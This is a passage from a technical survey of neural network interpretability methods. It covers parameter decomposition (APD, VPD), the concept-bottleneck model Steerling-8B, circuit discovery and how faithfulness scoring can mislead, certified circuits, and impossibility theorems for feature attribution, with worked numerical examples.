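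Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One was the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that stores five concepts in two dimensions. APD found one component per concept, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the correct weights, but the components were about 11% too short. In a version with 40 concepts in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were 6.5% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the components shrink because minimality and simplicity conflict, much as the sparsity penalty shrinks features in an SAE.

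Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. APD again found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of a second function. This mixing was more common when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers. APD often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer, and each component could take as much memory as the whole network. Braun and colleagues considered the method suitable only for toy models.

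### From toy models to a small language model

APD's successors used less compute to find components and tested them more strictly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced APD's estimates of importance with a small trained network that predicts which components can be removed on a given input. It checked these predictions by removing a random amount of each component predicted to be unimportant. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted this method to text, where importance depends on context. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", for example, only the second "bank" matters much for predicting "manager".

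Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, including its attention blocks, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, VPD, splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging way to switch unimportant pieces partly back on. This rules out a lookup table with a separate piece for every training text, because such a table would work only when all the other pieces are off.

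About 10,000 pieces remained in use, with an average of 205 on each token. The table gives the model's loss with different pieces in place. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it first reached that loss.

| Weights in place | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
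| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together the pieces reproduce the model almost exactly, but the important ones alone describe a model with about an eighth of the training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for an SAE on a single layer of GPT-4. A 2.9% rise in loss, Goodfire's figure, would bring this small model's loss to 2.79. The last column shows that the model had reached that level somewhere between 27% and 82% of the way through training.

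The decomposed model also matched the original much less closely when the adversary searched for longer. The divergence between their outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be the wrong target, because an adversary can exploit random noise in unused parts of the network and so rule out correct short descriptions. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

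Comparing VPD with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP block's output from its input, shows why it matters to train both methods on the same objective. VPD Pareto-dominated transcoders on loss and sparsity when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when both used the same objective, although the choice of objective affected VPD's results less than it affected those of transcoders.

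VPD pieces were about as readable as ordinary transcoder features. In the test, a language model had to find the one passage that did not activate a piece among several that did. VPD did well only after the experimenters ignored importance values below 0.1, which they justify by showing that those values hardly affect the loss. Some pieces seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative.

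VPD does largely remove one old problem, the dependence on the analyst's choice of dictionary size. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied VPD's capacity from half to four times the original, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. A similar count is weaker evidence of stability than a match between the pieces themselves, but with SAEs even the count changes with dictionary size.

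The weights on the loss terms remain a real choice. VPD has five terms, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe what happens when each weight is wrong:

- The penalty on the number of important pieces is among the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, reconstruction collapses. If it is too low, too many pieces are active at once.
- A penalty on pieces that are important too often interacts with the first penalty. If it is too low, training finds fewer pieces with more mixed meanings.
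- The term that makes the pieces add up to the original weights can be far larger than necessary without much harm.
- The random and adversarial reconstruction terms usually stay at equal, fixed weights.

Requiring the components to add up to the network's weights therefore barely restricts the decomposition. The trade-off is between using few components and reproducing what the network does, as with the sparsity weight λ in an SAE.

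There is little evidence that weight components are useful. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one by hand and made the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. Compared with this edit, a small adapter trained on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects, while one trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers had also chosen the task because a few components seemed to deal only with emoticons.

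### Building the concepts in

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues chose the concepts before training the model. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged these into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text. They then trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to predict both the text and the labels.

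A concept module sits between the main body of the model and the matrix that scores possible tokens. In simplified form, it writes the final activation as *h* = Σ *c*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + *r*, where *c*ᵢ is the strength of concept *i*, *v*ᵢ is its direction, and *r* is everything that the named concepts leave out. If token *y* has scoring direction *w*_y, its score is exactly

Σ *c*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *w*_y) + *r* · *w*_y.

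If two concepts contribute 3 and 1 and the remainder contributes 2, the named concepts account for 4 of the 6 points. Changing *c*ᵢ steers the model without retraining it.

The sum is exact only for this last step. It does not explain how the rest of the model, which holds about 96% of the parameters, computed the strength of each concept. Any behaviour outside the 33,000 concepts also ends up in the remainder, which has no readable name, and this is a serious limitation when looking for dangers that nobody thought to label.

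Built-in concepts seem to reduce performance only slightly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from that of less training. A better test compared models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of compute. The module imposed a small penalty that stayed constant as compute increased, while the models' concepts became more accurate and better aligned with their labels.

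Other design changes have made models more readable without an apparent drawback, which is evidence against the idea that readable models must be weaker. Cammarata reports that later improvements to the architecture of InceptionV1, an early image model, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) shrank each expert in a mixture-of-experts model to one neuron without a nonlinearity, and found that this can improve both compute efficiency and interpretability.

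A fixed vocabulary provides one kind of stability automatically, because two teams that train models on the same concept list can compare them name by name without matching features afterwards. But an analyst chooses the list, and the same name could refer to somewhat different directions in two models. Madsen and colleagues tracked concept prediction, separation from the remainder, reliance on named concepts and alignment with labels across scales, but none of these measures compares one training run with another. An auditor also cannot add such a vocabulary to a finished model without further training.

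### The four units compared

The figures below come from different models and tests, so they can't establish that one unit dominates another. The SAE legibility and stability figures are from Paulo and Belrose.

| Unit | Faithfulness | Legibility | Usefulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Leave a reconstruction error; 83–89% of variance explained on GPT-2 | Average automated score of 0.72 | Worse than simple baselines on several tasks | 30–42% of features shared between two seeds |
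| MLP neurons | Exact if all are kept; loss up 2.9% with 7.8% of expert neurons | About 90% of poles have one main job, depending on thresholds and text | Detection usually below trained classifiers; steering about equal to trained methods | Same neurons every time, but descriptions depend on the text |
| Weight components | Almost exact together; loss up 8% with only the important ones | Similar to transcoders once small importance values are dropped | One edit, worse than a trained adapter; no evidence on detection or auditing | Number in use steady when capacity changes eightfold |
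| Built-in concepts | Exact for the last step only | Names chosen in advance; alignment improves with scale | Direct steering; no evidence on hidden behaviour outside the vocabulary | Same vocabulary every time; no evidence on whether retraining preserves meanings |

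## Can a circuit be faithful, small and reproducible at once?

A circuit explains a single behaviour of a network, which is often what an auditor wants. Its parts can be neurons, as in the study of subject-verb agreement by Arora and colleagues, but most circuit research uses attention heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them.

The most common test case is indirect object identification, in which a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which are connections from one component to a later component that reads its output. Researchers look for a small subset of these edges that can do the task without the rest.

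### How researchers find and score a circuit

A method called ACDC removes edges one at a time and restores an edge only if the output changes noticeably without it. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between two prompts.

To score the result, the experimenter replaces the signal on every excluded edge, runs the model and compares its output with the full model's. Wu and colleagues use pairs of prompts such as "The books on the table" and "The book on the table". If *M* is the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural verbs, then

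faithfulness = (change in *M* with the circuit) / (change in *M* with the full model).

If *M* rises by 0.8 in the full model and by 0.6 with only the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75. Other studies use the KL divergence between the two outputs, which is zero when the probabilities match. Arora and colleagues also run the reverse test, called completeness, in which they disable the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears.

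To compare circuit sizes fairly, *MechRL* (2026) uses only circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 from each method. Even then, a search can miss the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of a three-part circuit that breaks if any single part is removed but still works if a particular two are removed together. A method that tests one removal at a time would stop at three parts when one is enough.

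Some studies also test a larger circuit than the one they report. They select individual edges, but if they select any of a component's outgoing edges, they keep all of them during the test. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this shortcut raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Why the replacement changes the score

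Experimenters usually replace an excluded signal with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt (resampling). The parts inside the circuit receive the replacement value, so the choice of replacement affects what they compute.

Suppose a component in the circuit outputs max(0, *u* + *s* − 5), where *u* comes from inside the circuit and *s* from outside it. On the prompt under study, *u* = 3 and *s* = 4, so the output is 2. Setting *s* to zero gives an output of 0. Replacing *s* with its average, say 3.5, gives 1.5, and replacing it with its value on another prompt, say 5, gives 3. The same circuit therefore reproduces 0%, 75% or 150% of the original output, depending on how the experimenter replaces *s*.

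*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice because it need not be a neutral value for the model. If *s* were 4 on every prompt, it would carry no information about the task, yet setting it to zero would still turn off the component. Using averages avoids that problem but removes variation that the model may need. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this criticism but still uses averages, partly because they lead to much more complete circuits than resampling does.

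### When the worse circuit gets the better score

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores pick out the better of two circuits. They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on 14 tasks. Four tasks used pretrained language models, and ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small models with known internal computations.

They then compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method for the same task. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts, using KL divergence, and its behaviour on unseen prompts. For all but one task, the behaviour score was how often the circuit's answer matched the full model's. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the worse behaviour score had the higher faithfulness score. The replacement was always resampling for the behaviour score but varied for the faithfulness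 score.

| Circuits compared | Replacement in the faithfulness score | Misranked pairs | Average behaviour lost in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, pretrained models | Value from another prompt | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| EAP-IG, pretrained models | Average | 46.2% | 1.54 points |
| ACDC, InterpBench | Value from another prompt | 8.4% | 0.34 points |
| ACDC, InterpBench | Zero | 51.9% | 1.52 points |

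A coin toss would misrank about half the pairs, so the scores with averages and zeros were almost useless for choosing among these circuits. But the choice rarely mattered much, because most of the circuits behaved about equally well. It mattered more among circuits that Geng and colleagues made by editing published ones. On a task about comparing years, scoring with zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the higher-scoring circuit in the misranked pairs did 25.5 points worse on average.

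The increases in the table are partly due to the choice of behaviour score. It uses resampling, which gives a faithfulness score that also uses resampling an advantage over the other two. The 24.4% figure is stronger evidence of a problem, since both scores used the same kind of replacement. Some of those cases may still arise because the scores measure different things. A tiny shift in probability can change the answer when two options are nearly tied, while a larger shift may leave it unchanged when they are further apart.

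Geng and colleagues tested whether the replaced signals caused the errors by restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on unseen prompts. Because they made up to 50 attempts per case, this shows that the replaced signals can decide a ranking, but not how often they are the main cause. Changing the faithfulness formula is not a reliable remedy either. Across all the replacements, three faithfulness measures agreed on the worse circuit in 8.5% of comparisons on the pretrained models.

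### How many circuits explain one behaviour?

Several circuits in the same network can all score perfectly, so a perfect score does not identify a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to test every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In that network, 85 different circuits each computed XOR perfectly on their own.

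Each circuit could also be read in many ways. If a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are, an analyst who counts anything above 0.3 as "true" will read the neuron as an OR gate, while one who sets the threshold at 0.7 will read it as an AND gate. Méloux and colleagues found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

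Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its steps. The neurons had to respond correctly both during normal operation and when the researchers changed their values. They tried two algorithms for XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, so results from single-task networks may exaggerate the problem for language models.

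The problem occurs in a language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify the indirect object when every edge outside the circuit is set to zero. Each new search penalized reusing edges from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting circuits, A and B, had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.

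With A removed, the rest of GPT-2 chose the right name only 46% of the time, although it still contained 1,193 of B's edges. Either B depends on the 96 shared edges or the other edges interfere with it. A circuit that works in isolation may therefore fail at the task inside the full model.

Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with only three edges. When they ruled out any one of those edges, they could still find other good circuits, so even a circuit this small need not contain an essential edge. But their accuracy test is fairly easy to pass, because the circuit only has to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

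### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two circuits with few edges in common might still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which the model has to produce D after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data and repeating each search three times.

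The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers to switch between two rules that used different components, and the tests detected the difference.

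Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis much more widely and reached a less reassuring result. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, so Mahale examined whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, including the discovery method, replacement, metric, size threshold and prompt wording. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how widely the circuit spread.

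Two combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the early layers were responsible, and the next (28%) was that the late layers were. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Circuits with the same number of edges led to different statements 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. These figures measure disagreement between statements only. The circuits themselves shared few edges, with a median overlap of 4% across all sizes.

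The comparison with random circuits depends heavily on size:

| Edges in the circuit | Discovered circuits: chance of different statements | Random circuits: chance of different statements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Large random circuits look stable because they touch almost every component and so always receive the same description. The overall disagreement of 0.2746 is low partly because it includes discovered circuits with 5,000 or more edges, which also all receive one description. Among circuits small enough for the description to vary, disagreement is closer to 45%.

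Mahale rejects the idea that these circuits are interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were right or wrong on the same examples 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a third of the circuits had just ten edges, and accuracy rose from 51%, about what guessing would give, to 95% as circuits grew. Disagreement between circuits that can't do the task is little evidence that capable circuits aren't interchangeable. At the sizes where agreement reached 92%, a low kappa mostly means that the few mistakes fell on different prompts.

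The study covers one model and one task, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. But it shows that standardising a single setting would achieve little. Fixing the metric, the most influential setting, reduced overall disagreement only from 73% to 59%.

### Why circuits vary

Wu and colleagues separate three kinds of variation, which have different remedies.

Some variation comes from the sample of prompts, and a better estimate of each edge's importance can reduce it. Suppose a signal rises steadily from 0 to 5 during the first half of the path between two prompts and then stays at 5. The output equals the signal until both reach 4, then stays at 4, so the signal's true effect is 4. EAP-IG multiplies the signal's total change, 5, by the average slope of the output with respect to the signal. That slope is 1 for the first 40% of the path and 0 afterwards, so the estimate is 5 × 0.4 = 2.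 Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the slope by the signal's change at each step and adds the results, which gives 4. In tests on four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much between samples as EAP-IG's did, and were about as faithful.

Better estimation does not remove the variation caused by rephrasing. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence, GPT-2's circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. In one case, a circuit taken from one sentence and used in another to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular verbs instead. Changing the template can therefore change the mechanism, although changing token frequency did not in the copying task.

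*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also tested circuits on different versions of a task. A circuit that EAP found on two-person sentences had a faithfulness of −0.62 on three-person sentences. But its faithfulness was only 0.07 on two-person sentences, so EAP had already failed to find a faithful circuit before the wording changed.

The remaining variation, between scores on individual prompts, is mostly harmless. Faithfulness divides by the full model's change in *M*, which can be close to zero. If the full model's *M* changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, the faithfulness is 6, though the two differ by only 0.05. On one prompt, Wu and colleagues saw the distance from perfect faithfulness jump from 0.27 to about 80 as they added edges. Reporting the raw difference too would prevent a misreading, as it would for loss recovered.

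### Attribution graphs and near misses

Circuits made of SAE features have another source of instability. An attribution graph uses gradients to estimate how changing a feature at one layer would affect the features at the next. This estimate assumes that the same features stay active, but in a top-k SAE they often don't, because a small change can push one feature out of the top *k* and let another in.

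Suppose *k* = 2 and the three highest scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. Turning off an earlier feature lowers the second score to 2.8. The graph predicts that the second feature will fall by 0.2, but it drops from 3.0 to 0 because the third feature now outranks it. The third feature jumps from 0 to 2.9.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that turning off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. For one pair on Pythia-70M, the median relative error in the predicted changes was 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Choosing the top *k* again after adding the predicted changes reduced the error to 0.121.

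The corrected graph was nevertheless worse at predicting the model's output. On subject-verb agreement, its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for a baseline that predicts no effect. The swapped features change the SAE's reconstruction by more than the model's real activation changes. In the model, the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test held that part fixed. The result covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, but it shows that a graph that describes the SAE more accurately can be worse at describing the model.

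The SAE's design causes much of this instability. With ordinary SAEs, which have no top-k cutoff, the standard graph's error was only 0.075 on a version of the same model. But these SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than top-k SAEs at the same layers, as in the earlier comparison of stability across seeds.

Graphs are also harder to reproduce because each leaves out features that only just missed selection. Li translated graphs between SAEs trained from different seeds by writing each feature as a mixture of the other SAE's features. The translation recovered 85% of a graph when it could use all the other SAE's features, but only 47% when limited to the active ones. Adding the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff closed 73% of that gap.

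### What certification guarantees, and what it costs

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) guarantees that a circuit will stay the same after limited changes to the examples used to find it. The method deletes each example with probability *p*, runs circuit discovery on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the circuit if the component appears in more than a share τ of runs, and rules it out if it is absent from more than that share. It leaves all other components undecided and omits them from the circuit too.

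With 99.9% confidence, each decision holds for any dataset that differs by at most *r* additions, deletions or substitutions, where

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. With *p* = 0.99, it covers 59.

Certification made circuits smaller on the language tasks without reducing accuracy. Certified GPT-2 circuits matched EAP-IG's 100% accuracy with 38–75% fewer edges. Certification took only about 2.4 times as long as finding one circuit, because the runs can share most of their computation.

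The main drawback is that the method can leave many components undecided. With 50 images per class and a guarantee for more than about three edits, it made no decision on 50–75% of components in an image model. With 500 images, that share stayed below 30%. The large guarantees for GPT-2 came from sets of 100 prompts with *p* = 0.99, so each run used an average of one prompt. Such a procedure is unlikely to keep a component that matters only for some prompts.

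The accuracy results for image models are also weak evidence of faithfulness. On a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits were right 94% of the time, while the full model was right only 7% of the time. A faithful circuit would have reproduced the model's mistakes. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles.

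The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of replacement, metric or discovery method, and prompts in a new template would usually require more edits than it allows. Like agreement between SAE seeds, the guarantee also doesn't show that the result is correct.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm rather than whether their circuits share the same edges. They change the parts of a model outside its circuit to produce variants that should use the same algorithm, then check whether a second model's activations resemble the first model's as closely as the variants' do. For six hand-written algorithms, the test correctly separated networks that sorted their input from networks that counted it. The test can show that two models work alike without identifying how they work, but for language models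 it still requires finding a circuit first.

### Which goals conflict

A circuit can be both faithful and reproducible, since the full model trivially is. The difficulty comes from also requiring the circuit to be small. Suppose a model has two separate routes, either of which is enough for a task. The smallest circuit contains only one route, so two analysts may choose different ones. If each analyst includes both routes, they agree and describe the model fully, but the circuit is larger.

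A rule for breaking ties, such as always choosing the earlier route, would produce the same small circuit every time. But the circuit would omit the other route, so an auditor who disabled the reported one might wrongly expect the behaviour to stop. When a model has redundant routes, a circuit can be small and reproducible and still do the task, but it can't also be a complete account of how the model does it, even with better measurement.

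Small size also trades off against faithfulness once a circuit has no superfluous parts, but the certified GPT-2 circuits suggest that many published circuits still have some.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, which standard statistical practice can reduce, from non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well. EAP-IG's sensitivity to the sample of prompts is largely estimation error. Inflated scores from extra edges, extreme scores from division by nearly zero, and rankings that depend on the replacement are also failures of measurement. Differences between templates, however, are real, and averaging over templates would hide them. An analyst should report a separate circuit for each group of templates, even though this makes the full explanation longer.

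## Is any of the conflict mathematically unavoidable?

The argument about redundant routes is a small impossibility proof. If either of two routes is enough for a task, the smallest circuit can't be a complete account. The broader published theorems mostly concern an older kind of explanation called feature attribution, which scores how much each input to a model mattered. In that literature, a "feature" is an input, such as a loan applicant's income, not an SAE feature.

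SHAP, an attribution method, averages the effect of adding an input over the orders in which the inputs could be added. Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, adds up the model's gradient along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input.

### Ranking two correlated inputs

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of inputs can have all of these properties when some inputs are correlated:

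- **Faithful:** if a model gives one input a higher score than another, the ranking puts that input higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, with no ties.

The proof needs one assumption, the Rashomon property. It holds if, for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first input higher and another that scores the second higher. The property is named after the Rashomon effect, in which several models have similar accuracy but compute different functions (*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, 2026).

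Suppose a lender trains the same credit model twice with different seeds. Applicants' incomes and debt-to-income ratios are strongly correlated, so a model can rely more on either one and be equally accurate. In the first model, income has an importance score of 0.30 and the ratio has 0.20. In the second, the scores are reversed. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Either order is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

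In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal. A lender who relied on SHAP would cite insufficient income if the model was trained with one seed and excessive debt if it was trained with the other. Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP computes the right scores for each model, so a lender who uses only the first model can truthfully cite income.

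Under the definition of faithfulness above, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness, though the theorem's name suggests otherwise. A ranking faithful to the first model must put income first, and one faithful to the second must put the ratio first, so no single ranking can be faithful to both, even if it leaves other pairs undecided. Completeness matters only under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking must never reverse a model's order but may leave features tied. A ranking that ties income and the ratio is then faithful to both models, and the conflict arises only if completeness rules out ties.

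The Rashomon property is easy to prove when two inputs are interchangeable in the data. Exchanging their roles in any model gives another model with the same expected loss and the two inputs' scores swapped. Real inputs usually differ at least a little, and a large enough difference determines which one scores higher. In one simulation by Caraker and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.7, the order flipped about half the time when both inputs had equal effects and never when the effects differed by 0.2. With the same difference but a correlation of 0.9, the order flipped 48% of the time in one of their experiments and never in another. To find out whether the theorem applies to a particular pair, an analyst has to retrain the model and check whether the order changes.

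### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues avoid the conflict by training many models, averaging each input's scores across them, and reporting a tie where the averages don't clearly differ. In the loan example, both inputs average 0.25, so the lender can tell every applicant that income and debt-to-income ratio are jointly the main factors, whatever the random seed.

Averages from a limited number of models will rarely be exactly equal, so the method needs a rule for ties. For *M* models, it computes

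*Z* = (average difference between the two scores) / (σ / √*M*),

where σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. It reports a tie if *Z* is between −1.96 and 1.96. If the average difference is half of σ, five models give *Z* = 1.12, a tie, while 25 models give *Z* = 2.5, a clear order. A tie may therefore mean only that the analyst trained too few models. To get the order of a pair right 95% of the time, the analyst needs about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true average difference. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, Δ was about 0.15σ, so the formula asks for about 120 models.

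Averaging over several models makes rankings more repeatable. On artificial data, the order of correlated inputs flipped 16–19% of the time with a single model and 3–4% with an average over 25 models.

But the lender can't tell from the average whether the model now in use relies more on income or on the ratio. The average describes what models trained this way tend to learn. If there are five interchangeable inputs, a single model ranks them in one of 120 possible orders, and the average contains no information about which one. Caraker and colleagues call this information unreliable because it would change on retraining. Someone studying the training method therefore has good reason to ignore it, but an auditor of a single model wants to know what that model does, even if others trained the same way do something else. For purposes like auditing or debugging a deployed model, Caraker and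 colleagues recommend reporting the single model's scores with a warning that they are unstable.

Madsen and colleagues propose instead to reduce the number of equally good models in advance. Training on labelled concepts, as they did with Steerling-8B, rules out many of the alternative internal structures that would have predicted text equally well. Developers can use this method, but it doesn't help someone examining a finished model.

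### Scores that add up but don't predict

The second theorem does not require retraining. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the scores of all the inputs add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. Scores of 3 and 3 for a difference of 6 are complete in this sense, but because they are tied, they would not give a complete ranking in Caraker and colleagues' sense. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

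Suppose an analyst wants to use an input's score to tell whether the model behaves in way A or way B when that input changes slightly, for example whether a higher income would raise or lower the output. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that behave in way A, and sensitivity the lowest over all models that behave in way B. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores,

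specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. An analyst who is right at least 90% of the time about every model of type A can't guarantee being right more than 10% of the time about models of type B.

Suppose two models each take a single input *x*. Model A outputs *x*. Model B outputs 3*x* until *x* reaches 0.5, and 2 − *x* after that. Both output 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at the actual input *x* = 1, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the input a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in *x* from 1 raises the output of model A and lowers the output of model B. Linearity extends the example to models with many inputs, because the counterexample can be a model in which only one input matters.

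This theorem shows that having both completeness and linearity doesn't make a score a reliable guide to what happens when an input changes. Caraker and colleagues misdescribe it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

The result describes the worst case over all the models in a rich class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, and it requires the baseline to include values outside the range of changes the analyst cares about. For linear models, most attribution methods give the right answer. But the problem also occurs in networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better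 than guessing on both questions. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

An easy remedy is to change the input, run the model again and see how the output changes. For a small enough change to the input, the plain gradient also gives the right answer, +1 for model A and −1 for model B.

### When two opposite changes would both work

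The third theorem concerns a conflict between usefulness and a kind of stability not among the four introduced earlier. Here the model stays fixed and the input changes slightly. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) consider explanations that tell people how to change a decision. An explanation provides recourse if, whenever the person is able to make a change that would help enough, it points towards such a change. It is robust if it varies continuously with the input, so that nearly identical cases never get very different advice. They prove that for some models no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust.

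One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. The contrast score is *x*², where *x* is the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person. A user wants to raise the score by at least 1 and can change *x* by at most 2. At *x* = 1, the advice has to be to lighten the background, because raising *x* by 2 gives 3² = 9, while lowering it by 2 gives (−1)² = 1, the same score as before. At *x* = −1, the advice has to be to darken the background, for the same reason. Between −0.75 and 0.75, either direction works.

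If positive numbers mean "lighter" and negative numbers mean "darker", advice that varies continuously from negative to positive has to be zero somewhere. A user whose picture falls at that point gets no advice, although either change would help. Advice that always helps has to jump from "darker" to "lighter" somewhere, so two users with almost identical pictures will get opposite instructions.

The conflict disappears if no input has more than one nearest acceptable input. Fokkema and colleagues prove that pointing to the nearest acceptable input is both robust and helpful if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. The picture example breaks this condition because very light and very dark backgrounds are acceptable but those in between are not. Alternatively, the method could report every direction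 that works, though the user would no longer get a single answer, as with ties in a ranking. The advice would then change from "darker" to "either" to "lighter", which makes it much easier to define a sense in which the advice changes gradually.

### Two dictionaries for one network

An auditor of a language model usually has one network with fixed weights and wants to know what its parts are. Of the three theorems, the one by Bilodeau and colleagues applies most directly to this case, with the features at one layer as the inputs and the later layers as the model. A complete and linear score for a feature then can't guarantee a correct prediction of what happens when the auditor turns the feature up, unless the auditor knows more about the later layers. The last step of Steerling-8B is linear, so the contributions of the concepts there predict the effect of changing them. Elsewhere, the auditor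 can measure the effect by changing the feature and running the network.

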